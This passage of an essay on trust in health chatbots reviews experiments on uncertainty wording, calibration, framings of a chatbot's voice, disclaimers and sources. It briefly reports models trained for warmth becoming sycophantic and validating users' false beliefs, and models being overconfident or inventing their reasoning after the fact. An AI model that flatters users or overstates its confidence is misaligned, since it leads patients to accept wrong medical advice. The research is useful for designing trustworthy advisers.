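| "There is uncertainty" on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% | 79 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 75 |

The last column reweights the results, assuming that people would react in the same way to a more accurate chatbot.

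When the AI said "I'm not sure", people accepted 52% of its wrong answers, down from 67%, and were no less likely to accept its right ones. The comparison of right and wrong answers was exploratory, but the rise in overall accuracy from 64% to 73% was statistically significant. An impersonal expression of uncertainty had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

In the experiment itself, where the AI was wrong half the time, people without it were right more often (74%) than people with plain AI answers. They said they had used an internet search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group with plain answers. An AI adviser therefore has to be accurate enough to make up for the searching it replaces. If p is the share of its answers that are right, people with plain AI answers do as well as people without AI when:

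0.885p + 0.330(1 − p) = 0.779p + 0.647(1 − p)

This gives a break-even p of 0.75. When half of the answers include "I'm not sure", the break-even point falls to 0.58. A chatbot that is right 65% of the time on questions like these would therefore make its users less accurate if it always sounded sure, but more accurate if it expressed doubt in half of its answers.

The doubt helped even though it gave no clue to which answers were wrong, because the researchers had attached it to answers at random. It presumably made people more careful with a chatbot that deserved little trust. Putting the doubt in the right places could help more. With the impersonal phrase, participants accepted 94.8% of right answers that came without doubt and 83.1% of those that came with it. They rejected 32.8% of wrong answers without doubt and 48.0% of those with it. For a chatbot that is right on 80 of 100 questions,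 the number of good decisions would then be:

- Doubt on every wrong answer and no right one: 80 × 0.948 + 20 × 0.480 = 85
- Doubt on every right answer and no wrong one: 80 × 0.831 + 20 × 0.328 = 73

The same phrase can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the chatbot knows when it is likely to be wrong.

### How far to trust a model's confidence

A language model's internal probabilities indicate to some extent whether its answers are right, but its explanations don't convey this to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model assigned internally to its answer with the confidence of people who read its explanation. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, while the reader is 95% sure that it is right.

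The 301 participants judged answers to exam and trivia questions, most of which weren't about health. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, and people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

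In a second set of experiments, people read explanations that described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. When the researchers looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulated a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, but no participant used such a chatbot.

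Recognising doubtful answers did not help participants give better answers of their own. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

An example shows why users should consult another source when a chatbot is unsure. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says it is sure about 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

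| What the chatbot says | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 64 | 6 | 91% |
| "I'm not sure" | 16 | 14 | 53% |

A user who rejects every doubtful answer makes 64 + 14 = 78 good decisions, fewer than the 80 she would make by accepting everything, because the doubtful answers are still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But if she takes the 30 questions with doubtful answers to a pharmacist who settles 27 of them correctly, she makes 64 + 27 = 91 good decisions. A chatbot that flags its doubtful answers helps mainly by reducing the number of questions she has to ask the pharmacist from 100 to 30.

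Each chatbot has to be tested to find out how reliably it recognizes the limits of its knowledge. Steyvers tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores may not apply to current ones. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that leading models often misjudge those limits and tend to be overconfident. A model's stated confidence can also be less accurate than its internal probabilities, which users rarely see. Patients therefore have reason to treat a chatbot's "I'm sure" as weak evidence until someone has published how often its health answers are right when it says so.

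Even a good estimate of uncertainty can mislead users if the chatbot displays it badly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

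The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for each step made them less likely to search the internet or check the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps partly because the questions were so hard.

One possible reason is that the red shading measures uncertainty about wording. If a model gives similar probabilities to "physician" and "doctor", the chosen word may turn red although the advice would be the same. A false claim in predictable wording may stay unshaded and look safe. The scores for each step may also have made the answer seem already checked. Villavicencio and colleagues did not limit the study to answers with accurate uncertainty scores, because they wanted to show people what current methods produce. More accurate scores might have led to better decisions.

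### An official voice and a friendly one

The role a chatbot plays can change how people respond to its errors. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, report a 2024 study in rural Rajasthan in which 61 community health workers saw pictures of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots. The chatbots gave the same information in different voices. Asked when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, one stated the answer, another said what 84% of local health workers did, a third quoted a colleague named Radhika, and the last cited Health Department guidelines.

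The workers received both right and wrong advice and decided whether to follow it. Some cases were clear, such as those about vaccination schedules. In others, official rules clashed with local realities, such as when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects.

| Voice | Clear cases: right / wrong advice accepted | Unclear cases: right / wrong advice accepted | Times preferred, out of 61 |
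|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% / 55.6% | 85.7% / 53.3% | 22 |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% / 57.1% | 71.4% / 80.0% | 36 |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% / 90.0% | 93.8% / 100% | 53 |
| Health Department | 90.5% / 9.1% | 88.9% / 7.1% | 11 |

The department's voice did best in both kinds of case. If 80 of 100 answers were right, its clear-case rates would give 91 good decisions, compared with 62 for the colleague's story. The 9.1% and 7.1% acceptance rates for wrong answers come from small numbers, apparently one of 11 and one of 14. But one or two answers couldn't explain the contrast, because participants accepted about 34 of the 36 wrong answers presented with the colleague's story.

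These users had worked in the job for 15 years on average and had been through official training, so unlike ordinary laypeople, they could compare the chatbot's claims about the guidelines with what they remembered. One said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". A patient who has never read the guidelines can't make that comparison, so an official style might make every answer, including the wrong ones, more believable to her.

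The standard for judging the unclear cases is also debatable. Following the training materials, the researchers counted it as right to keep urging the family to accept a birth in a health facility. A worker who agreed to stop may have been thinking of families who would become aggressive. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a colleague's experience usually serves these workers well. But "Radhika" was invented, so her advice was not based on anyone's experience.

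Training a model to sound friendly can also change its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth became less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. This happened even though the instructions for making replies warmer were to add empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we" while keeping every fact unchanged. Perhaps a model that learns to validate people's feelings also learns to validate their beliefs, for example by telling a frightened patient that she is right to stop taking her statins.

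This differs from the experiment in Rajasthan, where the information stayed the same and only the voice changed. A warm chatbot can therefore do harm both by making more mistakes and by making its mistakes easier to accept. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier should retest its accuracy.

### Disclaimers, sources and extra steps

Most chatbots show a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this notice with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. Four groups read a series of cards that each described a risk and gave an example. In one example, someone writes that "my partner and I" want to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Some groups read about risks specific to health, and some also read how language models produce such errors.

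The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (Cohen's d = 0.45). Warnings about health lowered trust more than general warnings did. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but did not have this effect when people felt lonely and wanted company.

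The cards did not make participants more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher confidence would not necessarily have been better, since people can be confident and wrong about when to use a chatbot. The experiment did not measure whether participants accepted right or wrong advice, so the cards could resemble design B or design C. Every group saw a notice, so the experiment also can't show whether the usual short notice has any effect.

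People who knew less about language models trusted them more to begin with, and the warning cards lowered their trust the most. If these people had trusted chatbots too much, the warnings reached the right audience. But users read the cards before the conversation, so they can't learn from them which specific answers are wrong.

Sources can help a layperson judge a particular answer. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, much as long, fluent answers made people overconfident in Steyvers's experiments. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources, which offer a way to discover a mistake, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

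Links to sources help only if people open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked pages for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if the link's title agreed with it. A chatbot could make checking easier by quoting the sentence that supports its claim, but a layperson may still not know whether the source is reliable.

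Designers can also add a step before the user accepts an answer, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. A chatbot might ask the user to commit to her own view first, make her wait, or ask whether she is sure. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance, though the effects varied across tasks and users.

Some of that variation makes sense, because thinking again helps a health worker who knows the vaccination schedule, but a layperson can't work out whether two drugs interact just by thinking again. Committing to an answer first can even backfire. In the German experiment with spoken AI recommendations, people who had already chosen a diagnosis became more confident when the AI agreed with them, even though its agreement was uninformative. Laypeople would probably benefit more from a step that gives them new information, such as a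 prompt to check the leaflet in the packet. If every answer comes with the same step, users may learn to click through it, so it seems best to save it for doubtful or dangerous advice.

### Chatbots that fall for medical language

A patient who doubts a doctor in a video might ask a chatbot whether he is right, but the same cue that impressed her can also mislead the chatbot. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026, in which researchers tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. The models accepted the false claims about a third of the time.

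The models accepted about 9% of false claims written casually, like a social media post, but 46% of those written like a hospital discharge note. One such note recommended cold milk every day for bleeding in the oesophagus. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, suspects that models learn from their training text to associate clinical language with authority.

The comparison does not isolate the wording completely, because the casual claims and the hospital notes came from different sources. A single false recommendation in an otherwise genuine note may be harder to spot than a false claim on its own. Still, the gap matters to anyone who uses a chatbot as a fact-checker. Suppose that a chatbot confirms 95% of true claims in either style, a figure the study does not provide. The likelihood ratio of its confirmation would be:

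- Casual claim: 0.95 / 0.09 = 10.6
- Clinical claim: 0.95 / 0.46 = 2.1

A patient who started at even odds should be 91% confident in a casually worded claim after the chatbot confirms it, but only 67% confident in a clinically worded one. The people who make fake doctors can easily write in a clinical style, so the check would be weakest on the false claims she most needs it to catch.

Models and people are not always misled by the same things. The models were less likely to accept a claim when the prompt said that a senior clinician with 20 years of experience endorsed it, whereas a professor's name made false claims more credible to human readers. Omar told Live Science that models have learned to distrust the rhetoric of internet arguments but not the language of clinical documents. If clinical style is what misleads a chatbot, restating a claim in plain words before judging it might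 help, but developers would have to test this.

### What Goldman's five sources require of an adviser

Goldman's five sources of evidence suggest what an AI adviser should offer a user who can't judge its answers directly.

| Goldman's source | What the adviser should provide | Evidence from the experiments above |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Reasons that the user can check | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers; explanations alone did not |
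| Agreement | Support from independent sources | Not tested |
| Appraisals and credentials | No borrowed credentials | Mixed, and partly from trained health workers |
| Interests | A plain statement of who profits | Not tested |
| Track record | Published accuracy by type of question | Not tested |

**Reasons a user can check.** A layperson can't evaluate most medical arguments, but she knows a lot about her own health. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, propose that an AI system should state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For example, a chatbot could tell her that its advice about a painkiller changes if she takes a blood thinner or has had a stomach ulcer. She can check both without knowing any pharmacology. This would also help with Lange's exception for facts that the system did not consider, because the user would learn which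 facts matter.

Marchal and colleagues also want systems to explain what evidence they used and how much weight they gave it. They acknowledge that detailed explanations can overwhelm users or give them misplaced confidence, and that a model's description of its reasoning may be invented after the fact. A real source that supports the chatbot's claim is more useful than a polished explanation of how the chatbot reached it.

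**Agreement from independent sources.** If six web pages copy one guideline, an adviser should say so instead of listing six references. It should not present a second chatbot's agreement as an independent opinion if both tend to accept any claim that sounds clinical. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI systems could create a false consensus by producing content that seems to come from several sources. Tracing each claim to its origin would help, though it takes much more work than counting links.

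An AI adviser should not claim a licence or display signs of one, and several US states already have laws against implying one. There is little evidence on how much such signs affect users. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025), 165 people over 40 watched two short videos of an AI character in a nurse's uniform, standing in front of a hospital logo. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the uniform's contribution to their trust at 3.43 and the logo's at 3.52, both slightly above the midpoint, compared with 4.42 for subtitles.

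Nobody in that study saw the character without its uniform, and no condition tested wrong advice, so it shows only what people thought influenced them. Boumans and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, 40 students trusted a voice assistant more when it was labelled a specialist. In the other, with 260 participants, how expert a health chatbot seemed did not affect whether people intended to use it. Landrum's participants trusted an "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT, so a company may lose little by dropping the title "nurse".

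The hospital in the video had at least supplied the brochures the character used for its answers. A reasonable rule would be that an adviser may name an institution only for what it has done, such as "this answer comes from the hospital's leaflet on hip surgery". The department's voice in Rajasthan would break this rule, because the department had not approved the messages and some of them were wrong. It could comply if a real health department checked the answers.

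Marchal and colleagues propose hard-to-forge digital credentials that would identify a model's developer, its version and the main data behind it. Software could check these credentials automatically, much as a patient can look up a doctor in the medical register. Like the register, they would show where an answer came from but not whether it is right.

**Disclosed interests.** People respond to a speaker's interests mainly when someone spells them out, so a general statement that a company "may receive commissions" is unlikely to affect users much. A notice next to the recommendation could say that the company earns $8 if the user buys this supplement. That should make users more careful when the company has a reason to mislead them, without affecting their trust in answers that earn it nothing, such as those about chest pain. But the evidence comes from human speakers, and people may react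 differently to a company's interests. A disclosure can also make patients rely too little on the advice when they need the supplement.

**A track record by type of question.** An overall score can hide which types of question an adviser answers badly. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 57 of 60 questions about what medicines do and 23 of 40 about how urgent a symptom is, for an overall score of 80 out of 100. A user who knows only the overall score might accept every answer and make 80 good decisions. If the company publishes the chatbot's score on each type of question, she can take the questions about urgency to a nurse. If the nurse gets 36 of those 40 right, the user makes 57 + 36 = 93 good decisions.

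Marchal and colleagues go further and propose that a system meet agreed thresholds of competence in each field before it is widely used. They want experts to supervise the tests, and the tests to cover whether a system keeps up with changing evidence. They also suggest a public log of significant updates and retractions, which patients could use to check whether a published record still applies.

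Ecker's second experiment suggests that people would use such records. The effect was weaker for news outlets than for individual people, so it might also be weaker for a company's chatbot. A record helps only if the user trusts whoever compiled it, so Levy's objection applies here too.

### When users prefer the worse adviser

People may not listen to an honest adviser. When the health workers in Rajasthan had to choose between the colleague's story and the Health Department, 90% chose the colleague, whose wrong advice they almost always accepted. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, willingness to rely on the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when its answers included "I'm not sure". Marchal and colleagues concede that users may find an adviser that adds context and other viewpoints "unhelpful, irrelevant or pedantic".

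This could cancel out the benefit of a better design. Suppose that a company replaces design A, which led to 78 good decisions out of 100, with design C, which leads to 86. Some users leave for a warmer rival that leads to only 62. If s is the share who stay, the average stays at 78 when:

86s + 62(1 − s) = 78

This gives an s of two thirds. If more than a third of the users leave, the improvement makes people worse off on average, even though everyone who stays benefits.

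The experiments don't show how many people would leave. The health workers chose between pictures of chatbots, which takes less effort than abandoning a service they already use. They also had no chance to discover that one of the chatbots was often wrong. Over several months, some people might come to value an adviser that had warned them correctly, while others might get tired of the warnings.

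Some expressions of doubt also reduce people's willingness to rely on a system less than others do. With the impersonal "There is uncertainty", willingness averaged 3.36, slightly above the score for plain answers, but this phrase prevented fewer mistakes than "I'm not sure". A designer might use the impersonal phrase for minor matters and the personal one where a mistake would be dangerous, although the experiment did not test that combination.

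Warmth also helps, because even an accurate adviser can't help people who are afraid to ask it questions. One health worker said she could ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation and family planning, whereas the official one made her feel judged. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for entering 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100.

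Wadhwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the chatbot change its voice during the conversation. It would be friendly while the user explores a subject, then become formal and cite the guideline when the user is about to act, for example by giving a dose or referring a patient. They also suggest combining the voices by pairing a colleague's story with the official rule. They tested neither idea. Combining the voices might bring the benefits of both, but the official reference might also make wrong advice more convincing.

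Minimum standards would address the objection more directly, because users could not leave for a worse adviser if every adviser had to meet them. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what level of error is acceptable in fields such as medicine. Their proposal would probably work best for large companies that regulators can test and fine. It would do little to stop anonymous accounts from using AI-made doctors that are warm but wrong.
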